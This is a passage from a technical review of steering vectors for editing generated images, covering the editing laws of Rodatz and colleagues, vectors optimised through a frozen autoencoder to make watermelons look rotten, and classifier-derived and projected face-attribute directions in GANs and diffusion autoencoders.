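The five laws don't guarantee that an edit changes only the smile, because they place no constraint on identity, hair or background. They require only that edits be reversible and leave a face unchanged when its expression already matches the target. Suppose writing "smiling" on Anna's solemn face produced Maria's smiling face, and writing "not smiling" on Maria's face brought Anna's back. If every solemn face had its own smiling partner in this way, all five laws would hold.

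Rodatz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and illustrate it with four objects: a circle, a square, red and green. An edit that turns shapes into colours could match the circle with red and the square with green, or the other way round. The two versions are equally reversible, so the laws can't be used to determine which is the smaller change.

In practice, Anna probably stays recognisable largely because of the architecture. The same vector is added to every code, and the same decoder produces the faces before and after the edit. To swap Anna for someone else, the decoder would have to decode the rest of the code differently for smiling and solemn faces, which is possible but complicated. The laws don't guarantee the simpler solution, so we still need to check identity, background and other attributes.

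A comparison in the paper with CycleGAN runs into the same limit. A CycleGAN consists of two GANs that translate between two collections of images, such as solemn and smiling faces. It learns without pairs, and its cycle loss requires that translating an image there and back restores it. Rodatz and colleagues strengthen their method with PutPut and a discriminator that tries to tell edited images from real ones. They then prove that an ideal solution also solves the CycleGAN problem. Writing one label serves as one translator and writing the other label as the second. For a solemn face $x$, going there and back gives

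$$\text{put}(\text{put}(x, \text{smiling}), \text{not smiling}) = \text{put}(x, \text{not smiling}) = x,$$

by PutPut and then by Classify and GetPut.

They argue that their method also rules out some bad solutions that CycleGAN permits. For example, both of CycleGAN's translators could mirror the image, because two mirrorings cancel. According to the paper, PutPut prevents this, and it does when the attribute has three or more values. If every colour change mirrored the picture, going from red to green to blue would mirror it twice, while going from red to blue would mirror it once, so the results would differ.

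If the attribute has only two values, a $\text{put}$ that mirrors a face whenever the expression changes, and otherwise leaves it alone, satisfies PutGet, GetPut and Undo. It therefore also satisfies PutPut, as shown above. In this example, the promised advantage disappears for smiles and for CycleGAN's usual setting of two collections. A discriminator wouldn't help either, since a mirrored face usually looks as real as the original.

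Adding a discriminator can require unwanted changes to the faces. An ideal discriminator forces the edited faces to follow the same distribution as real ones. In White's count of CelebA, men make up 48 per cent of the solemn faces and 35 per cent of the smiling ones. If the edited solemn faces had to match the distribution of the smiling ones exactly, at least 13 in every 100 would have to change from male to not male. Balancing the share of men in the two groups of training faces would remove this requirement.

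The face experiment included PutPut but no discriminator, so this problem didn't arise there. The classifier could still cause the smile vector to change gender. If $\text{get}$ uses feminine features as weak evidence of a smile, a vector that makes faces more feminine raises the smile score, which PutGet rewards. Undo doesn't prevent this if the change is reversible. The appendix doesn't mention balancing smiles against gender.

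A good PutGet score is also weak evidence that the edited faces smile. The Classify term ties $\text{get}$ to human labels on real photographs, but the edited ones have no labels. Since the encoder and decoder train together, the decoder could learn to add a faint pattern that the encoder encodes as a smile. An independent classifier, or a person, would have to confirm that the mouth has changed. Rodatz and colleagues describe a general method for such loopholes, which is to imagine a network that satisfies the laws without achieving their purpose and then add a term to block that solution. The additional terms make training less stable.

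### When the edit erases information

Undoing the edit is difficult because many different smiles become the same solemn face. If a woman smiles faintly in one photograph and grins in another, changing both to "not smiling" should close her mouth in each. To restore the right smile, the solemn pictures must still differ somehow. The network could leave a trace of the grin in the cheeks or in barely visible pixel patterns, or it could restore an average smile, with some error.

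The problem is easier to see in another of the paper's experiments, which uses simple coloured shapes. It has separate edits for shape, colour and "blue-circleness" (whether the object is a blue circle). Shape and colour each have three possible values. To change either one, the edit adds a vector to a code of 32 numbers, as in the face experiment, with a different vector for each target value.

A fixed vector isn't enough for blue-circleness. Turning a red square into a blue circle erases its original colour and shape. A later edit to "not a blue circle" could produce a red circle, a green triangle or many other objects, but Undo requires the original red square. Rodatz and colleagues therefore let the edit pass along eight extra numbers, called a complement, which can store what the picture no longer shows. A linear layer combines the code, the target value and the complement into a new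 code and a new complement, so the change depends on more than the target value.

The smile edit has no complement, so its Undo term can reach zero only if the edited photographs preserve every detail of the original smile. That conflicts with making the solemn face look entirely natural. With a low weight on Undo, the network can lose some of that detail to make the face look more natural.

The paper's edit of handwritten digits also isn't limited to a fixed vector. A small neural network computes a new code from the image's code and the desired digit, so the displacement can differ from image to image. In the example pictures, the strokes keep their thickness, slant and angularity when the digit changes. Rodatz and colleagues chose the six examples for their contrasting handwriting, but say the quality was similar across the dataset.

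They also used the digits to measure how much information about the classes the trained edits retain. They trained a new classifier from an edit, trained a new edit from that classifier, and repeated the cycle. In 20 repetitions of each method, the classifiers lost accuracy at about the same rate as those trained on images and labels generated by VAEs. This test is better than a row of pictures, but it provides little evidence about the smile vector because it used a nonlinear edit on small grey images.

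### Larger models and text

The method's main attraction is its simplicity. It needs no paired photographs, and the face model has about a million parameters and trained without an adversary. Rodatz and colleagues say they did not explore how difficult training becomes with larger and more complex datasets or a wider range of architectures. They leave combining the method with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to future work.

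Their attempts with text suggest that larger and more complex data may cause problems. When they trained a network to change the sentiment of film reviews, it often returned the review unchanged, whatever sentiment was requested. Doing so satisfies GetPut, Undo and PutPut, and the penalty for failing PutGet was too weak to change this behavior. Raising the weight of PutGet could help, but it would also push the network harder to satisfy the classifier by any available means.

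They then added the editing laws to an existing system for rewriting Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. According to an automatic classifier, the original system achieved the requested sentiment in 84.6 per cent of cases. Further training gave 85.7 per cent with the system's own loss, 84.1 with the editing laws alone and 85.1 with both. None of the differences was statistically significant.

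## A vector optimised against a finished autoencoder: fresh and rotten watermelons

Joint training doesn't help when the autoencoder is already finished, so the vector has to fit the existing codes. In *Contrastive Steering Vectors for Autoencoder Explainability*, González Mora, Ponce and Martínez-Villaseñor (2025) froze a trained autoencoder and used gradient descent to find one vector that makes a fresh watermelon look rotten and another that does the reverse.

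They wanted to explain the autoencoder as well as edit pictures with it. If they could find the few entries of the code that control rot, a user would know what to change to get a different picture. So they cut the trained vectors from 1,000 entries to 20 and 10, and finally to two.

### Training a vector through a frozen decoder

Each training example is a pair of images, one without the attribute and one with it. Let their codes be $z_0$ and $z_1$. The method looks for a vector $v$ such that the shifted code, once decoded, resembles the decoded image of the other class:

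$$v^* = \arg\min_v\ L\big(g(z_1),\ g(z_0 + v)\big)$$

During training, the gradient passes back through the decoder $g$, whose weights stay fixed, and updates only $v$. The target is a reconstruction rather than the original photograph, so it has the same blur as the decoder's output, and $v$ doesn't have to correct for the decoder's errors.

The loss $L$ compares the activations that the two pictures produce in VGG16, a version of the object-recognition network that Hou and colleagues used to train their autoencoders:

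$$L(x_a, x_b) = \sum_{j \in J} \|\phi_j(x_a) - \phi_j(x_b)\|^2$$

Here $\phi_j(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $j$, and $J$ is a selection of layers from four successive blocks of the network.

An earlier version of this method used better targets. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, optimised a vector through a frozen GAN so that the shifted code would produce a zoomed, moved or recoloured copy of the same generated image:

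$$v^* = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\left[L\big(g(z + \alpha v),\ \text{edit}(g(z), \alpha)\big)\right]$$

An ordinary image-processing program makes the edit, so the target shows the same dog against the same background, and the loss penalises any other change. Training at many values of $\alpha$ also makes each value correspond to a definite amount of zoom or movement. But the vectors could not produce pictures unlike those the GAN had learned from. One colour vector turned red sports cars blue but failed on fire engines, because nearly all the fire engines in the training photographs were red.

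No simple program can make a watermelon rot. González Mora and colleagues therefore used a different picture, labelled "rotten", as the target.

### What a loss on pictures changes

If the loss were the mean squared distance between codes, $\mathbb{E}\|z_1 - (z_0 + v)\|^2$, the best vector would be the mean-difference vector, by Im and Li's theorem. Gradient descent would then slowly approach a vector that averaging gives directly.

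Comparing decoded pictures changes little if everything after the code is linear. Let $h(z)$ be all the VGG16 activations for the picture decoded from $z$, and suppose that $h(z) = Az + b$. The loss becomes $\mathbb{E}\|A(z_1 - z_0 - v)\|^2$, and the mean-difference vector still minimises it. But adding any vector that $A$ maps to zero gives an equally good answer, because it doesn't change the activations.

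With a nonlinear decoder, some pairs influence the optimised vector more than others. Suppose the code is a single number, one pair needs a shift of 1, and another needs a shift of 3. The average shift is 2. If the same change in the code alters the decoder's output three times as much around the second pair, the loss is $(1 - v)^2 + 9(3 - v)^2$, and the best shift is 2.8.

The loss can also favour vectors that make the edited pictures more alike. The method requires only that the two images in a pair have opposite labels. If the pairing is random, the expected loss splits into three parts:

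$$\mathbb{E}\|h(z_1) - h(z_0 + v)\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}[h(z_1)] - \mathbb{E}[h(z_0 + v)]\|^2 + \text{Var}[h(z_0 + v)] + \text{Var}[h(z_1)]$$

$\text{Var}$ is the total variance over all activations. The squared distance on the right is small when the edited pictures match the rotten ones on average. $\text{Var}[h(z_1)]$ doesn't depend on $v$, so it sets a lower bound on the loss. $\text{Var}[h(z_0 + v)]$ measures how much the edited pictures differ from one another, and a vector can reduce it by moving the codes to a region where the decoder produces similar pictures. If the loss were computed on the codes instead, the vector couldn't reduce the variance term, because adding the same vector to every code leaves their spread unchanged.

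On a collection of faces, this term would favour a smile vector that makes different people look alike. This effect matters much less for the watermelon pictures, which all show the same scene.

### One clip of a decaying watermelon

The pictures come from the dataset that Abayomi-Alli, Damaševičius and colleagues describe in *FruitQ* (2023). They extracted frames from time-lapse videos on YouTube and labelled each frame by how fresh the fruit looked. They list only one watermelon video, which is 55 seconds long, and the dataset's download page, *Fruit Quality Datasets (FruQ-DB)* (2022), links to the same video.

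González Mora and colleagues used 254 frames, 150 labelled "rotten", 53 "mild" and 51 "good". They counted the mild frames as good, so about half of the "good" frames show watermelons that had already begun to decay. They converted the frames to greyscale and shrank them to 160 by 90 pixels. Their autoencoder compresses each frame's 14,400 pixel values into a code of 1,000 numbers. They split the frames randomly into 203 for training, 25 for validation and 26 for testing.

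The autoencoder's training loss combined the VGG16 loss with squared pixel error, which made the shades of grey in the reconstructions more accurate. Training the vectors used the VGG16 loss alone and took 500 passes through the data for the good-to-rotten direction and 225 for rotten-to-good.

The good-to-rotten vector added mould, shrank the fruit and darkened the picture. The rotten-to-good vector reduced these signs of decay but also darkened the background. González Mora and colleagues treat the darkening as entanglement and suggest adding squared pixel error to the vector's loss. This could help because VGG16 was trained to recognise objects whatever the lighting, so its activations may barely change when the background darkens uniformly.

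It is odd that both edits darkened something. Across all the fruits in FruitQ, Abayomi-Alli and colleagues found that red, green and blue intensities tended to fall as the fruit decayed, so one would expect the rotten-to-good edit to brighten the picture. Two mean-difference vectors for opposite edits are exact opposites, but two vectors trained separately can have a part in common:

$$v_{\text{rot}} = a + c, \qquad v_{\text{fresh}} = -a + c$$

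Here $a$ changes sign when the edit is reversed, while $c$ stays the same. If $c$ darkens pictures, both edits will darken them. Taking half the difference, $(v_{\text{rot}} - v_{\text{fresh}})/2 = a$, would remove $c$, and decoding with $a$ alone would show whether $c$ caused the darkening.

Training in the good-to-rotten direction was also less stable and ended at a higher loss, despite running more than twice as long. González Mora and colleagues suggest a lower learning rate. Part of the difference in loss may be unavoidable, because the floor $\text{Var}[h(z_1)]$ is higher if the rotten frames vary more than the good ones.

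### From 1,000 dimensions to two

González Mora and colleagues trained each vector 50 times with different random seeds and then pruned the results in four steps:

1. For each of the 1,000 dimensions, a t-test checks whether the average of the 50 values differs from zero. If it does, the average becomes that entry of the vector. If not, the entry becomes zero.
2. Wherever the good-to-rotten and rotten-to-good vectors have the same sign, both entries become zero, on the reasoning that opposite edits should need opposite changes.
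3. Only the largest entries remain. The options were to keep 100, 10, 2 or 1 per cent of the dimensions.
4. A multiplier of 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 scales what is left.

The last two steps give 16 combinations for each direction, and González Mora and colleagues compared the pictures by eye. For good-to-rotten, they chose 20 dimensions at double strength. The result looked much like the edit with all dimensions, but it was less blurry, the mould was in the right places and the background hardly changed. For rotten-to-good, they judged 10 dimensions at double strength better than the full vector, though the background was still too dark.

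The t-test is a weak filter. With 50 runs and the usual 5 per cent threshold, an entry passes if its average exceeds 0.28 times its standard deviation across runs. All the runs use the same images, so that spread reflects only the random seeds. An entry can pass because the optimiser reliably gives it a small value, even if it has no visible effect on the picture.

*StyleSpace Analysis* uses a similar ratio but measures the spread across images. It takes 10 to 30 example pictures with an attribute, such as grey hair, and divides each entry's average shift by how much that shift varies among the pictures. A high score means the entry changes the same way from person to person, which is more relevant to an edit that should work on everyone.

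The same-sign rule removes an entry only when the common part $c$ is larger in magnitude than the reversing part $a$. Dimension 239, for example, has the values 11.31 and −20.19, which correspond to $a = 15.75$ and $c = -4.44$. The rule keeps this entry because the signs differ, so a good deal of the common part remains. This could be why the pruned rotten-to-good vector still darkened the background.

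Four dimensions appear in both pruned vectors:

| Dimension | Good to rotten | Rotten to good |
|---|---|---|
| 239 | 11.31 | −20.19 |
| 303 | −5.24 | 5.66 |
| 922 | 10.73 | −17.01 |
| 947 | 6.07 | −5.56 |

Only four of the ten dimensions in the smaller set are also among the twenty in the larger one, so the two edits evidently rely on partly different dimensions. If the two vectors had been exact opposites, all ten would have been in both sets.

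González Mora and colleagues report that two of the four are enough, but the paper is inconsistent about which two. They name 239 and 922 in most places, and their example pictures have the other two switched off. But in one sentence they write that 303 and 947, with their "original positive" values, are enough to turn rotten fruit good. The signs also conflict, because the example pictures use negative values of 239 and 922 to make the fruit rot, while the table gives positive ones. Swapping the table's columns would make the signs agree, and the mention of 303 and 947 would then probably be a mistake for 239 and 922.

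Whether a few entries can control an attribute depends on the latent space. *StyleSpace Analysis* scored three spaces of the same GAN from 0 to 1 on how far a single entry controls each attribute. The scores were 0.21 for the random input, 0.57 for an intermediate code and 0.87 for the numbers that scale individual channels of the generator. In an autoencoder, the entries may have no individual meaning. If the layers on either side of the code are linear, the first can rotate all the codes and the second can undo the rotation. Every reconstruction stays the same, but a vector that had two nonzero entries before the rotation may have a thousand after it.

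Pruning after training also leaves the surviving entries at values that suited the full vector, which may be why both edits needed double strength. A penalty during training lets those entries adjust while the others disappear. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, did this for language models. After each training step, they moved every shift $b$ toward zero by a small amount $\tau$, stopping at zero:

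$$b \leftarrow \text{sign}(b)\,\max(|b| - \tau,\ 0)$$

An entry stays nonzero only if the loss keeps pushing it away from zero. Their method also rescales each activation, so it isn't a pure steering vector. They report that it reduced toxic text more than two earlier methods while changing 100 to 1,000 times fewer activations. Their loss doesn't need pairs either, because it sorts each activation's values within each class and compares the two sorted lists in order. Another language-model method, *STR* (2026), fixes in advance which entries the vector may use, then fits the vector through a frozen decoder.

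### Two clusters in fifty runs

González Mora and colleagues expected the 50 runs in each direction to converge on a single vector. To check, they reduced the vectors to three dimensions with t-SNE, a visualisation method that mainly preserves which points are neighbours, and looked for clusters. The good-to-rotten vectors formed two clusters. The rotten-to-good vectors formed no clear clusters. The team interpreted this as a sign of convergence, but 50 widely scattered vectors could also show no clusters. The average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors would measure their agreement directly.

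They suggest that the smaller cluster is a local minimum, a solution that gradient descent can't improve with small steps although a better one exists elsewhere. Alternatively, the decoder may barely respond to some directions, so that different vectors produce the same edit. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves this for small edits. Let $J$ be the table of rates at which the outputs change with each activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some nonzero $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same first-order effect, and infinitely many vectors are equally good.

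Their experiments provide weaker support than the proof. In two language models, adding a random perpendicular vector of length one to the steering vector changed scores for traits such as politeness by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average, but a random vector that short might have almost no effect on its own. Two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 also gave similar scores, which could mean that neither had much effect.

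The watermelon autoencoder allows many different solutions. The codes of 254 frames can differ along at most 253 independent directions, and the mean-difference vector lies within those. An optimised vector can also have components along the other 747, which may move the codes far from those of any real frame. Comparing the losses and decoded pictures from the two clusters would help explain why the clusters differ. A clearly higher loss in one cluster would suggest a local minimum, while identical pictures would suggest that the clusters differ along directions the decoder ignores.

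The t-test used for pruning discards dimensions, not runs, so the final vector still averages over both clusters. With a nonlinear decoder, a point midway between two good solutions may be a poor one. González Mora and colleagues nevertheless describe their statistical filter as robust to outlying solutions.

### How far the evidence goes

Repeating the training 50 times tests whether the optimiser is consistent on these frames. It can't show whether the vector would work on another watermelon, because all 254 frames come from one clip.

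The random split provides little protection because, with 80 per cent of the frames in the training set, about 96 per cent of the held-out frames have at least one immediate neighbour there. Abayomi-Alli and colleagues' own results show how much such a split can inflate accuracy. The five networks they trained to recognise freshness were between 96.3 and 99.8 per cent accurate on randomly held-out frames. When they trained the same types of network to tell only fresh from rotten and tested them on a different dataset, accuracy was between 75.7 and 81.5 per cent. The new pictures had noisier backgrounds, which probably accounts for some of the drop.

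A single clip also makes the edit unusually easy. The fruit and the background stay much the same, so even a random pair of frames is close to a true before-and-after pair. A steering vector for faces, by contrast, has to work across thousands of people, poses and backgrounds. The rotten frames differ from the good ones mainly by the passage of time, so anything else that changed during filming, such as the light, could become part of the vector.

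González Mora and colleagues judge the edits only by eye. They report no flip rate, no measure of background change and no comparison with random vectors. They also didn't try the mean-difference vector, which they could have computed from the same codes in a few seconds, so it's unclear whether optimisation did any better. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), vectors learned by gradient descent can control language models well, but they need more training and tuning than vectors computed by averaging and are harder to interpret.

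The pruning has a similar gap. A convincing picture made by changing only 20 dimensions shows that changing those 20 can be enough, but another 20 might work as well. Editing with the remaining dimensions, or with 20 random ones scaled to change the picture by the same amount overall, would test whether the chosen ones are special.

González Mora and colleagues plan to add numerical measures, colour images, more varied subjects and other kinds of generative model. They note that the method handles only yes-or-no attributes, so it can't target the "mild" stage of decay, though that stage may appear as the vector's strength increases. The method also doesn't yet work with diffusion models, but they suggest training a separate vector for each denoising step.

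## Face edits in a diffusion autoencoder, and how to remove correlated traits

A single vector can edit an image in a diffusion model if one code guides every denoising step. Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) built such a model in *Diffusion Autoencoders*. Their encoder compresses a face into a semantic code of 512 numbers that captures the person, expression, age and lighting. A second code stores fine details such as strands of hair. To edit a smile, they add a vector to the semantic code and keep the second code fixed.

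This design largely fixes poor reconstructions, but an edit can still change correlated traits. For example, adding a necktie can also add a moustache.

### A semantic code and a noise code

Training mixes a photograph $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ in varying proportions:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

As $t$ rises from 0 to $T$, $a_t$ falls towards 0 and the noise takes over. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy picture, the value of $t$ and the semantic code $z = f(x_0)$, and learns to predict the noise:

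$$\min_{\theta,\,f}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, f(x_0)) - \varepsilon\|^2$$

The encoder $f$ trains together with this network. When noise hides most of a face, the noise is much easier to predict given the face's shape and expression, so the encoder learns to supply them.

To draw a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Preechakul and colleagues use a version of this process with no randomness after the start, so the code $z$ and the starting noise $x_T$ together determine the picture. Running the same steps backwards from a photograph gives the starting noise that would reproduce it, and this noise is the second code. It is as large as the picture, with 49,152 numbers for 128 by 128 colour pixels. The offset edit becomes

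$$x_\alpha = g(z + \alpha v,\ x_T).$$

Preechakul and colleagues trained the model on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs, and tested its reconstructions on 30,000 pictures from CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of part of CelebA. Lower values are better in both error columns:

| Model | Numbers in the code | LPIPS | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion autoencoder, both codes | 49,664 | 0.011 | 0.00006 |
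| Diffusion autoencoder, random $x_T$ | 512 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| StyleGAN2, code found by search | 512 | 0.168 | 0.016 |
| NVAE, a large VAE | 6,005,760 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

An older autoencoder loses whatever doesn't fit into its short code, but here $x_T$ holds the rest. With $z$ fixed and $x_T$ drawn at random, the person stayed the same and only details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth varied. A different $z$ gave a different person. Adding the vector to $z$ can therefore change the expression while keeping the original hair texture and background.

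Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a picture can be edited. A model trained only on faces reproduced a photograph of a horse well, but $x_T$ no longer looked like random noise and contained visible details of the horse. Changing $z$ may have little effect when $x_T$ already contains so much of the picture.

After smile edits, the average ArcFace similarity to the original photograph was 0.82, compared with 0.79 for StyleGAN. For wavy hair, the scores were 0.98 and 0.85. The StyleGAN scores include its reconstruction errors, and Preechakul and colleagues give no scores for unedited reconstructions, so it's unclear how much of the identity loss comes from the vectors themselves.

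### Taking the vector from a classifier

Preechakul and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the semantic codes for each attribute and used its weight vector $w$, which is normal to the decision boundary, as the steering vector. The method comes from InterFaceGAN, which Shen, Gu and colleagues developed for GANs in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019).

Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and scored them with an attribute network trained on CelebA. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and used 70 per cent of these to fit a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The smile boundary correctly classified 97 per cent of the remaining extreme faces but only 79 per cent of the other 480,000, partly because the attribute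 network makes mistakes on half-smiles.

A boundary normal gives a direction but no natural strength. For one of their tests, Preechakul and colleagues chose a strength for each face so that every edited face reached the same smile score:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{m - b - w \cdot z_i}{w \cdot w}$$

$b$ is the classifier's constant, and $m$ is the median score of real smiling faces. A solemn face therefore moves further than one already half-smiling.

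The classes are well separated in this space. The smile classifier's AUROC, the chance that a random smiling face scores higher than a random non-smiling one, was 0.99 on held-out pictures. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, this corresponds to a $d'$ of about 3.3, compared with 2.3 for White's VAE. The comparison is rough, because White measured separation along the mean-difference vector, and a direction found by training a classifier can separate the classes better.

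### When the classifier and the averages disagree

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the boundary that classifies best has the normal

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

The two vectors agree when the codes spread equally in all directions. This is roughly true of the GAN inputs that Shen and colleagues studied, which come from a standard Gaussian, but an autoencoder's codes usually do not spread equally.

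Suppose a smile adds 2 to the first entry of a code and nothing to the second. Within each class, both entries have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because both rise with the brightness of the photograph. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu_+ - \mu_- = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

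Classifying along $w$ is right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent using the first entry alone, because the classifier estimates the brightness from the second entry and subtracts it from the first. However, $w$ is a worse steering vector, because it points 39 degrees away from the true smile direction and adding it lowers the second entry, which a real smile does not change.

In other cases the boundary normal contains less of the correlated trait than the mean difference does. White's smile vector contained $-0.127$ of the male vector because men made up a smaller share of the smiling faces than of the others. Let the first entry record the smile, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class, and let the second be 1 for men and 0 otherwise, with a variance of about 0.24. If the entries are uncorrelated within each class, the formula divides each entry of the mean difference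 $(1, -0.127)$ by its variance. The result is proportional to $(1, -0.02)$, so the unwanted share falls from 13 per cent to 2 per cent. Gender gets little weight because the smile entry already separates the classes reliably.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tested the first situation in a two-dimensional simulation with a known attribute direction. The classifier's weight vector deviated from that direction when the noise in the two entries was correlated, or when one entry had a different scale. A "pattern" vector, which for yes-or-no labels is half the mean-difference vector, stayed aligned with it. But the simulation did not include a second trait that was more common in one class, which is when averaging gives the wrong direction.

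In *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models*, Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of vector on real faces. Their encoders turn a photograph into a set of vectors called identity tokens, which a text-to-image model uses to draw the same person in new scenes. The mean difference worked better for large changes such as baldness or a beard, and the SVM normal worked better for subtle ones such as rosy cheeks. They suggest that the SVM relies on a few highly informative entries, which aren't enough to produce a large change, while the mean difference is broader but less precise.

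That explanation is plausible but untested. The evidence consists of example pictures, and their caption mentions only the SVM. After adding the vector, Garibi and colleagues also rescale the code to its original distance from the average, so the total change to the code differs slightly between faces.

They also limit side effects by editing only some of the tokens. To find the tokens that control the lips, they crudely paste another person's lips onto a photograph, encode both versions and see which tokens change most. Five such pairs were enough for a stable selection, which they reuse for every face.

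### Subtracting a second trait

Neither kind of vector is safe from correlated traits. In the GAN that Shen and colleagues studied, the directions for age and gender had a cosine of 0.49, those for gender and glasses 0.52, and those for age and glasses 0.38. Making a woman look older also made her look male. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues subtracted the part of the age direction that lay along the gender direction. For unit normals $n_1$ and $n_2$, the new direction is

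$$v = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\,n_2.$$

This is orthogonal projection. Since $v$ is perpendicular to $n_2$, moving along it leaves the gender score $n_2 \cdot z$ unchanged. In the example pictures, faces now aged without changing gender. With several unwanted directions as the columns of a matrix $N$, the formula becomes

$$v = n_1 - N(N^\top N)^{-1}N^\top n_1.$$

Projection weakens the edit. If the two directions have cosine $c$, adding the projected vector $v$ raises the target score by $1 - c^2$ instead of 1. For age and gender, with $c = 0.49$, 76 per cent of the effect remains. With $c = 0.9$, only 19 per cent remains, so the edit needs 5.3 times the strength to reach the same score, and the code moves 2.3 times as far. The extra distance can be a problem because faces stopped resembling the original person when their codes were too far from the boundary.

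The loss matters most when two attributes are linked in reality, not just in the training photographs. Raised cheeks are part of a real smile, so removing them weakens the smile. But if age and gender overlap only because the older people in the photographs are mostly men, projection removes a bias in the data. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *InterFaceGAN*, a longer version of the work, that projection can't separate two attributes that share the same subspace, but they expect this to be rare when the code has many dimensions.

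Perpendicular directions can still be entangled. In StyleGAN's intermediate latent space, the age direction added glasses even though it was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction, so projection removed almost nothing. The effects can also be one-sided, which can't be seen from the cosine between two directions because it is symmetric. In the older GAN, moving along the glasses direction raised the age score considerably, but moving along the age direction barely changed the glasses score.

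### Editing one facial action at a time

Facial expressions are a hard test for these methods because facial muscles work together. The Facial Action Coding System divides expressions into action units, such as raising the inner brow (AU1), outer brow (AU2) or cheeks (AU6), or pulling up the lip corners (AU12). Certified specialists label these units by hand, which is expensive, and some units are rare in existing collections.

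In *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion autoencoder to generate more training images. They worked with DISFA and its extension, which contain about 45,000 images of 32 people, with intensity labels for 12 facial actions. The autoencoder was already trained on FFHQ, so they only had to fit linear models to its semantic codes and use those models' weights as steering vectors.

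#### Conditioning on the other actions

A plain model for AU1 also learns to use the outer brow, because the two parts of the brow usually rise together. Kirchner and colleagues therefore give the model the labels of the correlated actions as extra inputs. In the simplest case, the prediction for AU1 is

$$\hat{y}_1 = w \cdot z + c\,y_2 + b,$$

where $y_2$ is the labelled intensity of AU2. The edit uses only $w$. Since the model already knows $y_2$, it gains little by reading the outer brow from the code.

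For example, suppose the two actions have a correlation of 0.8, and each has its own entry in the code, plus noise with half the action's variance. Ordinary regression gives the weights $(0.53, 0.25)$, so the edit raises the outer brow nearly half as much as the inner one. When $y_2$ is also an input, the weights are $(0.42, 0)$.

Conditioning on the wrong label can create a new entanglement. Raised brows and a dropped jaw both make a face look surprised. Among faces with the same degree of surprise, those with lower brows tend to have a more open mouth. A model conditioned on surprise could therefore learn to raise the brows and close the mouth. Kirchner and colleagues draw a diagram of which labels influence which, and do not condition on labels that the target action helps to cause.

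#### Projecting out glasses

Conditioning requires pictures labeled for both traits, but the action-unit data have no labels for glasses. Kirchner and colleagues learned directions for glasses, beard, gender and age from CelebA and projected these directions out of the action vectors. Without this step, edits to the upper eyelids (AU5) or the nose (AU9) sometimes drew glasses on the face.

They also tried projecting the action vectors away from one another. Removing the AU12 direction from the AU6 vector eliminated the overlap between raised cheeks and a smile, while conditioning kept a small, physically plausible part of it. Because projection can weaken an edit in this way, they experimented to decide which directions to remove.

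The SSIM between the edited picture and a real photograph of the same person performing the action was 0.813 with plain vectors, 0.823 with conditioning and 0.830 with both methods. Both improvements are small, and the standard errors are about 0.003, so the second improvement is less certain than the first.

#### Neutralising the face first

An offset changes a face relative to its starting expression. Adding a full AU12 offset to a neutral face gives a broad smile of known intensity, but adding it to a face that is already half-smiling gives a stronger one. In training data, this would make the labels wrong.

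DISFA contains plenty of frames with no active action, so Kirchner and colleagues edited those. They also wanted new people, and the random faces that the autoencoder generates have unknown expressions. For these they trained a network $\mathcal{N}$ to read the actions and other attributes from the code, then adjusted each code to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{N}(z),\ y^*) + \lambda\,\|z - z_{\text{sample}}\|^2.$$

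The target $y^*$ sets every action to zero and leaves the other attributes unchanged. The second term keeps the code close to its starting point. Neutralising moves each face by its own displacement, so it isn't an offset edit, though the edit that follows is. Most expressions disappeared, but some complex ones left traces such as a slightly open mouth.

#### What the edits achieved

Kirchner and colleagues made 12 pictures from each neutral face, each showing one action. This gave about 160,000 edited pictures of real people and 160,000 of generated people. Measured with FaceReader, a commercial program for action units, the average absolute correlation between actions fell from 0.16 in the real pictures to 0.09 in the generated ones.

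Much of this fall comes from the design of the set. If every picture has exactly one of 12 equally common actions, at equal strength, the correlation between any two is $-1/11$, or about $-0.09$, even when every edit is perfect. An average of 0.09 is therefore about as low as one could expect, but it doesn't show how much conditioning and projection contributed. Comparing this set with one of the same design made from plain vectors would measure their contribution.

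In a separate test, Kirchner and colleagues edited photographs to match the actions in another photograph of the same person. Their edits came closer to the target than those of StyleGAN-NADA, which adapts a GAN using text, and MagicFace, a diffusion editor that takes the desired actions as an input. The faces they edited stayed within a recognition network's threshold for the same person, however many actions they changed, while MagicFace exceeded the threshold when it edited several actions. StyleGAN-NADA preserved identity well, mostly because it changed the faces little.

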